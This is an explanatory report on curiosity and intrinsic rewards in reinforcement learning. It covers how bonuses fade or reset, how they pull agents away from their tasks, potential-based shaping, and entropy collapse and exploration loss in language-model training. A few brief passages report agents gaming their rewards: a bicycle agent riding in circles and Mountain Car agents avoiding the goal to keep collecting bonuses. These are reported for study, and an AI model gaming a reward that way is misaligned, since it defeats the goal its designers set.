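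A reward that has faded can come back. In Montezuma's Revenge, LPM's reward gradually declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a region it had not seen before, and the reward spiked.

A reward based on learning progress can also run out too early. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that a model's error can temporarily stay flat or even rise during training while the model is still changing in useful ways. A reward based on the change in error is then zero or negative. Any such reward also needs a predictor that keeps learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, treats this as a defining feature of computational curiosity. A language model whose parameters stay fixed while it works does not meet that condition on its own.

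Information gain measures how much the agent's uncertainty about how the world works falls. Tossing a coin that the agent knows to be fair gives no reward, while tossing a coin with an unknown bias tends to give less as the tosses add up. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this reward tends to zero as data accumulates, provided that the agent's model can represent the true rules. In that limit, adding it to the task reward no longer changes how behaviour is valued. They point out that prediction error has no such guarantee in a random world.

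A curiosity reward that tends to zero can still shrink very slowly. For one class of models, Caron and colleagues show that the reward shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the world's rules are. Halving the reward takes 16 times as much data if d/α is 2, and 1,024 times as much if d/α is 8. Calculating exact information gain also takes a lot of computation, so designers often train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ.

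### Paying for control

Empowerment, the measure of control mentioned in the Crafter study, is counted in bits. If four actions reliably lead to four different places, empowerment is two bits, because two yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of four. If all four lead to the same place, it is zero. According to *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015), an agent that maximises empowerment moves towards states from which it can reach the most future states.

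This reward need not fade as the agent learns the results of its actions, because it depends on what the agent can do. A television that changes at random gives no reward, but one with eight channels and a reliable remote control gives three bits at every step. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the agent could stay in a fairly small area where it can switch between many states. The reward therefore gives the agent a lasting incentive to keep its options open, but not necessarily to explore new places.

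### An alarm and a display

Agents can also explore badly because a curiosity reward rewards the wrong thing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, demonstrate this with an imaginary machine that has a display and an alarm. The alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes. Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then leaves the display off. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display on. Every second step, the display shows a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour decided by a fair coin toss. The agent knows in advance how the display works, and can observe the alarm in both modes.

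Inspection is the better exploration by the test Viteri and colleagues propose, which is whether the agent can use its records to imitate what it would have seen if it had acted differently. An agent that inspects can do this because it knows the display's rule and can toss its own coins for the colours. An agent that plays can't reliably imitate the inspection result, because the alarm may still ring after any period of silence, and in the worst case it can only guess.

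Agents that maximise any of three common rewards choose play anyway:

- **Visit counts.** The machine produces only four different observations. After inspection nearly all of them are the same one, so its bonus shrinks quickly, while the display spreads the visits more evenly. Over 100 steps, play earns about 30 and inspection at most 21 (with β at 1). Viteri and colleagues prove that play wins for any fixed period of 64 steps or more.
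- **Prediction surprise.** Both choices are equally surprising at startup. After that, the random colours supply one bit of surprise every time the active display changes, and the blank display supplies none.
- **Empowerment.** The agent controls the digit on an active display, which is worth one bit every second step. It controls nothing on a blank one.

Information gain favours inspection if the agent has a fixed deadline or discounts later rewards. With unlimited time and no discounting, however, it gives no reason to inspect. The agent starts out believing that the alarm has a 1/2 chance of never ringing, a 1/4 chance of ringing at the first opportunity, a 1/8 chance at the second, and so on. Its uncertainty is the average of log₂(1/probability):

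1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2 bits

An agent can't gain more information than it lacks, so the total information reward can't exceed two bits. A playing agent also collects both bits eventually. After ten opportunities without a ring, the chance that the alarm will ever ring falls to 1 in 1,025. Inspection supplies one of the two bits on the first step, but getting it sooner doesn't increase an undiscounted total.

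The total count bonus has no such cap. The bonus for an observation shrinks with each repeat, but the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Over unlimited time, the total becomes infinite whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to distinguish inspection from play either.

Viteri and colleagues also prove that information gain selects the best exploration when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent starts by giving each of them a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, a policy that gathers strictly more evidence always earns a higher undiscounted total. The result does not cover the alarm because it has infinitely many possible delays. Some infinite sets of worlds qualify, but only under further conditions.

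Discounting helps in the alarm example but can hurt elsewhere. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between learning one fact now and learning both that fact and a second one 100 steps from now, with each fact worth one bit. With γ at 0.99, the single fact is worth 1 and the later pair about 0.73, so the agent chooses the single fact and never learns the second.

Measuring learning by how far beliefs move can also favor learning less. In another example, an agent can learn four yes-or-no facts at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is correctly higher for the first option, at four bits versus three. A reward that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for learning all four facts and 3 for learning three, because several small updates move the agent's beliefs further in total than one large update.

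These results describe agents that maximise their reward perfectly. A trained agent may not do this, so it might inspect or play for other reasons.

### Decay schedules and resets

Designers can lower the weight on a curiosity reward, β, before the reward fades on its own. Caron and colleagues let this weight shrink over time. In the coin example, the task reward outweighs the curiosity reward as soon as β drops below 0.08, even though the agent still can't predict the coin. With β halved from 0.1 to 0.05, the curiosity reward for visiting a place falls below the task reward after six visits instead of 25.

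But a decay schedule lowers β over time regardless of what the agent has learned. If β reaches zero before the agent finds the goal in a maze, the agent has no reward to guide it.

Resetting the bonus has the opposite effect. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, gave their agent a memory that starts empty in every episode, meaning every new attempt at the game. The reward has two parts:

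curiosity reward = 1/√n × (a lifetime factor between 1 and 5)

Here n measures how many similar situations the agent has met in the current episode. The lifetime factor comes from RND and is larger for situations unfamiliar across all episodes. Because this factor can't fall below 1, the agent still gets the full episodic bonus the first time it visits a place in a new episode, even if it visited that place in thousands of earlier episodes.

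Badia and colleagues acknowledge that this reward never vanishes, so it would always partly drive the trained policy, and developers could not easily turn it off. They therefore trained one network with many values of β, including zero, and gave it the current value as an input. Setting that input to zero selects the behaviour learned from task reward alone. A successor, Agent57, added a controller that adjusts how much the agent explores during training. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

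Henaff and colleagues later compared resetting and lifetime bonuses directly. Their agents had to cross a series of rooms with deadly lava walls, and earned a bonus for reaching new map coordinates. A score close to 1 is nearly perfect:

| Number of different maps | Lifetime bonus | Resetting bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| No map repeated | 0.00 | 0.87 |

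The lifetime bonus ran out too soon when the maps varied. Exploring the top-left corner of one map used up the bonus for that corner in all the others, even though those corners might contain something different. A lifetime bonus based on counts of the game's text messages instead of coordinates scored 0.99, even when no map was repeated.

A bonus that runs out can also be useful. Suppose an agent faces several long corridors, only one of which leads to a reward, and each episode is just long enough to walk down one. A bonus that resets each episode gives the same amount for every corridor, so the agent has no reason to switch. A lifetime bonus runs out in the first corridor, so the agent moves on to the next. In a game with a similar layout, an agent with the lifetime bonus scored 0.96, while one with the resetting bonus scored 0.10.

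Henaff and colleagues got more reliable results across different settings when they multiplied the two kinds of bonus. NovelD, the curiosity reward used in the Crafter study, also combines them. It rewards moving to a place that is less familiar according to RND, but only on the first visit in each episode. A multiplied bonus runs out for good once its lifetime part reaches zero. Never Give Up avoids this by keeping the lifetime factor at 1 or more.

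## When does a curiosity reward pull an agent away from its task?

A curiosity reward can lower an agent's task score in two ways. It can change which behaviour earns the most reward, so that even perfect training produces an agent that neglects its task. Or it can leave the best behaviour unchanged but offer easy bonuses early in training, so that the agent settles into collecting them before it finds the task reward.

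### Two paths and time for one

Suppose an agent starts every attempt at a fork and has time for only one path. The task path passes five places that pay a curiosity reward and ends at a goal worth 1. The side path passes 20 such places and has no goal. If each place pays β, the weight on the curiosity reward, the totals are:

task path = 1 + 5β

side path = 20β

The two paths earn equal total reward when β is 1/15, or about 0.067. When β is 0.05, the task path earns more, 1.25 compared with 1.00. When β is 0.1, the side path earns more, 2.0 compared with 1.5, even though it earns no reward from the task.

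If the bonus fades with repeated visits, it soon stops drawing the agent to the side path. With β at 0.1 and a visit-count bonus, an agent that always picks the path with the higher current total takes the side path on its first, third and 13th attempts. After that, the side path's total is 1.0 and the task path's total is always higher, so the agent never goes back. If the bonus resets before every attempt, the totals stay at 2.0 for the side path and 1.5 for the task path, and the agent never takes the task path.

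An agent with time for both paths would take both and lose nothing, much as the rats that could eat more played without ending up lighter.

The example assumes that the agent knows the current totals, but in training it relies on estimates that can be out of date. Morere and Ramos (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* that when an agent learns one combined value for task reward and bonus, that value still includes old bonuses after the bonus has shrunk. The agent may then explore too much, or get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring places.

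### Mixed results on Atari games

Curiosity rewards had an early success on Montezuma's Revenge. To leave the first room, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature and fetch a key, so an agent that acts at random rarely earns any reward. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* reports that after 50 million frames, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus had seen 15 rooms, compared with two for an agent without a bonus.

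In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether such bonuses help in other games. They paired the same learning algorithm with different bonuses, tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained the agents for 200 million frames per game. For comparison, they trained an agent without a bonus that explored by occasionally taking a random action.

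On Montezuma's Revenge, the agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and the best reached 5,000, while the agent with random actions did poorly. But on the other five games that researchers considered hard to explore, the bonuses generally did no better than random actions, and on Gravitar they did clearly worse. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except Seaquest, while RND and a prediction-error bonus only matched random actions.

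Tuning on a single game may explain part of this, since a weight that suits a game with almost no task reward may be too high in other games. Ali Taïga and colleagues also left out some techniques that were critical to RND's original results.

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared an agent given the RND curiosity reward with a task-only agent on 61 Atari games. On average across the games, the chance that the curious agent outscored the task-only agent was 0.49 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52). Results varied widely between games. The curious agent did much better on Montezuma's Revenge and much worse on James Bond, where task reward is easier to find.

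### What the task reward already teaches

*Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) found that three common curiosity rewards, including RND, can hinder learning when task reward is dense, meaning it arrives often.

How often the reward arrives turns out to matter less than what it teaches. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step resets the agent's position but leaves the path where it was, so the agent has to remember what it has found. The researchers varied the task reward and tried two bonuses. E3B pays at every step, and pays more for observations unlike earlier ones in the same attempt. NovelD pays only for first visits. The table gives the success rates for RetNet,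 one of five types of network with memory that they tested:

| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Payments for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Small payments for returning to known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Small charge for wrong steps | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

When the task rewarded progress, the agent learned well without a bonus, and adding the E3B bonus made its performance worse. The same happened with three of the other four networks that had memory. NovelD did little harm and improved one network's success rate from 0.67 to 0.82, probably because it gives a bonus less often and so interferes less with the task reward.

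The rewards for returning to known squares were just as frequent, but the agent learned nothing useful from them. Even if an agent collected them forever, they would be worth only about 0.16 after discounting, compared with 1 for success. Agents without a bonus still pursued these rewards instead of success. Adding either bonus restored RetNet's success rate to about what it was when only success was rewarded.

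Penalizing wrong steps stopped exploration. The best policy stayed the same, because an agent can avoid the penalty by learning the path, but the success rate fell to zero for every type of network. The agents still chose their moves largely at random, but only among moves they had learned carried no penalty. The NovelD bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty and still restarted exploration, so a bonus can be useful even when it is smaller than the penalty.

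An agent without memory did worse with E3B, falling from 0.06 to 0.00, because it could not use what it found. In a different task, agents had to repeat ten symbols in reverse order, and their actions did not affect which symbols they saw. Neither bonus changed the success rate on that task by more than 0.08.

### Conditions for crowding out

A curiosity bonus is most likely to pull an agent away from its task when the bonus is large compared with the task reward, does not fade, and takes up time the agent needs for a task it could learn without help. This is least likely when the agent would rarely find the task reward without a bonus, or has time for both exploration and the task.

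The right size for a curiosity reward is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a selection of games, and none gave consistently better results. A curiosity reward about as large as the task reward greatly improved the RND agent's score on James Bond but lowered it on Yars' Revenge. On James Bond, a curiosity reward larger than the task reward also did better than a much smaller one. A larger curiosity reward therefore doesn't always pull the agent further from its task, perhaps because the extra exploration sometimes uncovers more task reward.

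A curiosity bonus that fades may waste training time but need not affect the final policy. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent bonus may bias trained policies away from the best solution.

### Checking against a task-only policy

Chen and colleagues developed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) to adjust the balance automatically during training. Its constraint is that the curious policy must earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so EIPO also trains a second policy to maximise task reward and compares the two. The curious policy learns from this reward, in which the curiosity part already includes its weight:

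reward = (1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward

new α = old α − step size × (curious policy's task return − task-only policy's task return)

When the curious policy earns less from the task than the task-only policy, α rises and task reward counts for more. In the two-path example with β at 0.1, the curious policy takes the side path and earns 0 from the task, while the task-only policy earns 1. The task path becomes the better choice once α passes 0.5. With the paper's step size of 0.005, α would take 100 updates to rise from 0 to 0.5. If neither policy has found the goal, both earn 0 and α doesn't change, so the curious policy can keep exploring.

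Chen and colleagues first tested this on a small map. The agent earned task reward at a spot near the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom moved to random places before each attempt, which kept the RND bonus from fading. The RND agent earned less task reward than the task-only agent, and EIPO earned slightly more than either.

On the 61 Atari games, EIPO's average chance of outscoring the task-only agent was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for plain RND. Its average chance of outscoring an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule was 0.59. A fixed schedule can't increase exploration late in training when a game needs it. In Carnival, for example, α fell near the end and the score jumped.

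EIPO also kept the benefit of curiosity on hard games. On the games where RND beat the task-only agent, EIPO averaged 436 and RND averaged 385, on a scale that uses the task-only agent as its reference, though the confidence intervals were very wide. A method that kept the curious policy close to the task-only policy without comparing their task rewards scored only 1.5. Forcing the policies to behave alike seems to have prevented most of the useful exploration.

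The gains were less consistent with a prediction-error bonus than with RND. EIPO could also keep an agent from finding a larger reward if its task-only policy has converged on a small one. A curious policy that explores elsewhere would earn less at first, which would raise α and push the policy back towards the small reward.

### Separate policies and distracting apples

Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues (2019), in *Scheduled Intrinsic Drive*, trained one policy on task reward and another on curiosity reward instead of adding the two rewards together. Their software divides each attempt into as many as eight parts and picks one of the policies at random for each part. Both policies learn from all of the agent's experience, so the task policy can learn to reach a goal that only the curiosity policy has found. Because the rewards are separate, the curiosity reward doesn't change what is best for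 the task policy, but exploring still takes up about half of the training time.

This method also helps in the reverse case, where small task rewards crowd out exploration. In a 3D level called AppleDistractions, the agent starts between two corridors. One contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at its far end. The best policy is to fetch the large reward, but the apples are much closer. The apples easily distracted agents trained on task reward alone, or with an added RND or prediction-error bonus, and these agents did not reliably find the large reward. The agent with separate policies learned to reach it in all three runs. The apples do not affect this agent's actions while its exploring policy is in control.

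Separating the policies does not always help. In a maze with exits that were very hard to get through, an agent with an added prediction-error bonus reached the goal in one run of three, while the version with separate policies never did. Separate policies did not help RND there either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the task policy had nothing to learn from before the first reward, so the agent wasted half its time acting at random. Separation did help with their own bonus, which tends to reward passing through doorways and other bottlenecks, and that agent reached the goal in all three runs.

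Morere and Ramos also keep the rewards apart, but combine them when the agent chooses an action:

value of an action = task value + κ × exploration value

If an agent learns separate values for task and curiosity rewards, developers can set κ (kappa), the weight on the curiosity value, to zero at any time, and the agent immediately acts on its task value alone. When training has mixed the two rewards into one value, lowering the curiosity weight affects only future rewards, and the agent has to unlearn the old bonuses.

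### Bonuses that cancel out

Potential-based shaping keeps a single policy and changes the form of the bonus. It is the safeguard against the soccer-playing agent that keeps touching the ball. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a similar failure from 1998, in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. That failure led Ng, Harada and Russell to prove in 1999 that a bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it has this form:

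bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ (phi), the potential, is a fixed score for each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the start has a potential of 2 and the goal has a potential of 0. One route to the goal passes through a state with a potential of 5, and another through a state with a potential of 1:

first route: (0.9 × 5 − 2) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 − 5) = 2.5 − 4.5 = −2

second route: (0.9 × 1 − 2) + 0.9 × (0.9 × 0 − 1) = −1.1 − 0.9 = −2

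The potential of each state along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent can't change that. The first route still gives the agent 2.5 at the beginning, which may guide it while it learns.

The proof requires the potential to be bounded. In tasks that end, the final states must also have a potential of 0, or a potential that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. If the first route ended at a state with a potential of 3, it would gain an extra 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, and that could change which route is best.

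The potential can change during training as long as the software uses the same value for a state when the agent arrives and when it leaves on the next step. Bahrpeyma warns that software can break this requirement when it trains on stored experience and pairs an old potential with a newer one. The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns.

Ordinary novelty bonuses don't cancel out, so they can change which policy is optimal. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents a method for converting any curiosity reward into a form that preserves the optimal policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, the method outperformed earlier conversion methods and the unconverted bonus, so preserving the optimal policy need not make exploration worse.

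### Scoring what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended potentials to agents that learn as they act. Their potential scores the agent's whole history, including what it has found out, instead of only its current state:

bonus = γ × φ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

The potential φ could be, for example, the number of distinct places the agent has visited. The researchers prove that a bonus of this form never changes which way of learning is best across a range of possible environments, and that no other form guarantees this.

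Researchers tested the theorem by training agents to play two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, with ten pulls per game. They based the bonus on a potential equal to the number of pulls of whichever machine paid out first. With this bonus, the agents improved faster and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers used the number of pulls directly as a reward, the agents learned to stay with the first machine that paid out, even if it was the worse one.

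For an agent learning a policy for a single environment, the potential must also have an upper limit and never fall. It therefore eventually almost stops rising, and from then on the bonus can hardly affect which policy is best.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The potential is the number of levers the agent has tried. Once it has tried them all, with γ at 0.9, the bonus is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, whichever lever the agent pulls. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. A different bonus, given for variety in the last ten pulls, made agents keep switching away from the rewarding lever.

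The choice of potential also affects how well agents learn. In Mountain Car, the car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a goal on the other. Agents that earned a bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the attempt and the bonuses. Using that distance as an ordinary potential removed the incentive to avoid the goal but did not help the agents learn, possibly because they lost the bonus each time the car rolled back. Agents learned to reach the goal sooner with a potential based on the greatest distance so far, which never falls.

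Prediction error can rise and fall, so it doesn't meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing part of it with the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached on a fixed set of examples. The agent can't keep raising that accuracy by watching a noisy TV.

The theorem doesn't establish how long an agent must train before the bonus stops mattering. In a very large world, the bonus could still be drawing the agent away from its task when training ends.

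## Does training on task reward wear exploration away?

Some agents train on task reward alone from the start, and others do so after developers switch off a curiosity reward partway through training. In both cases, whether the agent keeps exploring depends on how exploring affects task reward and on how often the agent already explores. A model with one adjustable number captures both effects.

### A habit controlled by one number

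Suppose that at the start of each attempt an agent either explores first or goes straight to its task. It explores with probability p, which depends on a single parameter θ (theta), called a logit:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

A logit of 0 makes p 0.5, and a logit of −4.6 makes it 0.01. Let Δ (delta) be the average task reward of attempts that include exploring minus the average reward of those that don't. Then:

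expected reward = reward without exploring + pΔ

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, change each parameter in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times that increase, so each update is:

change in θ = learning rate × p(1 − p) × Δ

**Exploration that lowers reward becomes less frequent.** If exploring lowers the reward by 0.1 and the learning rate is 1, the probability of exploring, p, falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 130 updates. The decline slows as p(1 − p) shrinks, and p takes about 950 more updates to reach 0.01.

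**Exploration recovers slowly once it has become rare.** Suppose the tasks change and exploring now raises the reward by 0.1. At p = 0.5, the logit rises by 0.025 per update. At p = 0.01, it rises by only 0.001, about 25 times more slowly. Getting from 0.01 back to 0.5 takes as many updates as the decline did.

Recovery is also less reliable in practice because training software estimates Δ from a sample of attempts. GRPO, a common method, has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. With eight attempts per question and p at 0.01, about 92 per cent of groups contain no exploring attempt and so provide no evidence on whether exploring would have helped.

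**Training does not select against a habit that never affects reward.** If Δ is zero, the average change in θ is also zero. An agent that explores in 20 per cent of its attempts before training should still explore in about 20 per cent afterwards, although chance differences between samples can raise or lower this rate.

A harmless habit can still decline when it competes with another way of succeeding. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* gives each possible behaviour its own logit. The update to each logit is then proportional to the behaviour's probability times its advantage, meaning how much better it scores than the agent's current average. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns 0, with or without exploring:

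| Behaviour | Before training | When 99% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without exploring | 30% | 95% |
| Explores and succeeds | 10% | 4% |
| Fails | 60% | 1% |

Both ways of succeeding have the same advantage, but the agent uses one of them three times as often, so that one initially gets three times the update, and the gap then widens. If exploring had started out more common, it would have taken over instead. Geodesic found that when the two start out equal, chance in which attempts are sampled early can decide which one takes over, especially with small batches and large updates.

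Geodesic points out that toy models do not prove that language models behave this way, but there is some evidence of a similar pattern. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes theoretical work on an early stage of training in which models overwhelmingly sample tokens they have already explored instead of the best ones.

### Habits that spread alongside success

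In the one-logit model, Δ is the difference in reward between attempts that include exploring and attempts that don't. Exploring need not cause that difference. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule for how training changes any trait that an observer can read off a model's output:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω and the trait

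Here ω (omega) is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of a given output. If 20 per cent of attempts include exploring, an update that multiplies the probability of those attempts by 1.1 and of all others by 0.975 raises the share to 22 per cent. The rule is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection in animal populations. Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines even though the reward doesn't target it.

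Soubki and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, not on a trait that some answers carried. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. If no answer carried the trait, training could not change how common it was. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, which was sometimes wrong. The equation closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed.

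Training could strengthen or weaken exploration because of what happens alongside it. If a model's careful attempts tend to include both looking around and checking the answer, training may reinforce the looking around even if only the checking helps. If exploring mostly happens in attempts that run out of steps, it may decline even where it did no harm.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring why traits spread during training. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments.

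An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, explains how variety could have this effect. A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced only there, while a general habit gets reinforced wherever it works, provided that what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others. The model is about reward-seeking, where an agent reasons about how to get a high score, but the same argument applies to any way of thinking that helps in enough of the training environments.

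Looking around before acting could be one of these general habits. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the reward in 60 per cent of tasks and subtracts 0.1 in the other 40 per cent. If one logit controls exploring in every task, its average effect is:

Δ = 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14

Training then makes exploring more common in all tasks, including those where it lowers the score. The agent has acquired a drive to explore without receiving a curiosity reward. However, if it can tell which tasks reward exploring, it may learn to explore only in those. The prediction about varied training therefore doesn't establish whether agents will develop a drive to explore or better judgement about when to explore.

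Reward also can't separate two motives that lead to the same behaviour. Geodesic simulated an agent with two possible motives that performed equally well in training but differently in new situations. Training reinforced both, and the one more common at the start became dominant. Runs with different starting mixtures looked the same throughout training. By the same logic, instrumental exploration may look the same as a drive to explore as long as exploring increases reward during training.

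### Entropy collapse in language models

Most evidence on exploration in language models comes from measuring policy entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability more evenly over possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 1.39, while one token at 97 per cent and three at 1 per cent each give about 0.17.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training unless developers intervene. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the full run, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and the models had already made 76 per cent of their eventual improvement. The researchers fitted this relationship:

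performance = −a × e^(entropy) + b

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.7, performance is 0.43 at an entropy of 1, 0.54 at 0.5 and 0.60 at 0. Entropy can't fall below zero, so performance can't rise above b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that models trade entropy for performance and stop improving when entropy runs out. The fit alone doesn't prove that there is such a trade, because the fall in entropy and the rise in performance could both result from the model giving more probability to correct answers.

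Cui and colleagues attribute the steady fall in entropy in their experiments to training that mostly reinforced tokens that were already likely. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, entropy is 0.33. Raising the likelier one to 95 per cent lowers entropy to 0.20, while raising the rarer one to 20 per cent increases it to 0.50. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that an unreasonable assumption distorts their estimate of changes in entropy. A later test supports at least the direction of the estimate. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) found that a similar calculation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between saved versions of a model 95.5 per cent of the time, excluding failed training runs.

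Agents that use tools can also lose entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 updates, and concludes that the agent had stopped exploring.

The reward is only one influence on entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three other influences, which are how varied the training data are, whether the model trains on attempts from an older version of itself, and the clipping threshold, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping settings affected entropy even when the rewards were random. Random rewards can't favour or penalise exploring, so a fall in entropy alone doesn't show that exploring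 lowered the reward.

### Why low entropy is not a lost drive

An agent can explore thoroughly with almost no entropy. If it always opens every unfamiliar file before starting work, its next action is easy to predict, but it still learns about its surroundings. The mice in the labyrinth explored efficiently partly because they tended to alternate left and right turns. Conversely, a model that chooses at random between "big" and "large" has some entropy but learns nothing by doing so.

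"Exploration" also has two meanings here. Researchers who study entropy usually use it to mean that a model produces varied attempts for the training software to compare. A drive to explore is a drive to investigate things within an attempt. Varied attempts help training find better behaviour, but an agent can make them without investigating anything.

A fall in entropy may be entirely beneficial. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, with four equally likely correct solutions and 16 equally likely wrong ones. The entropy of its complete answers is 2.77 nats. If training raises the success rate to 90 per cent, and the correct solutions remain equally likely, as do the wrong ones, entropy falls by a third, to 1.85 nats. The model makes fewer mistakes but hasn't lost any way of solving the problem.

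To examine where language models lose entropy, Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six methods, with one run per combination. The methods that kept the most entropy did not reliably produce the best scores. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model still solved 71 per cent of the mathematics problems in MATH500. Entropy was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, so training can reduce entropy partly by removing uncertainty from attempts that would have failed.

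The models did lose some useful variety too. Yu and colleagues grouped valid solutions by their core mathematical strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, e^(entropy over strategies). Four equally common strategies count as 4. If one accounts for 85 per cent of solutions and the other three for 5 per cent each, the effective number is 1.8. This number shrank to some extent in every trained model for which they could report it. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, but they describe the link as exploratory.

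Entropy measured on mathematics problems therefore can't replace watching what a trained agent investigates in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Can trained models reach fewer solutions?

Losing strategies matters most if a model can no longer solve some problems at all. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As an invented example, suppose a base model (the model before this training) has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Training raises the chance to 80 per cent on seven problems out of ten and lowers it to zero on the rest:

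| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 70% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Software had rewarded the trained models for correct final answers or code that passed its tests. These models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

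Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the base models' success. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, at least 24 of them with correct reasoning, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. In programming, a solution has to pass every test, which makes guessing unlikely to work. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made models more likely to use reasoning they could already produce, and often narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

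Researchers at Nvidia reached a different conclusion with ProRL, a recipe for much longer training. They found many tasks on which a base model failed no matter how often they sampled it, while the trained model succeeded every time. The gains depended on enough training time and on tasks that were new to the model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can expand what a model is able to solve, in this case through a planned sequence of training problems, called a curriculum.

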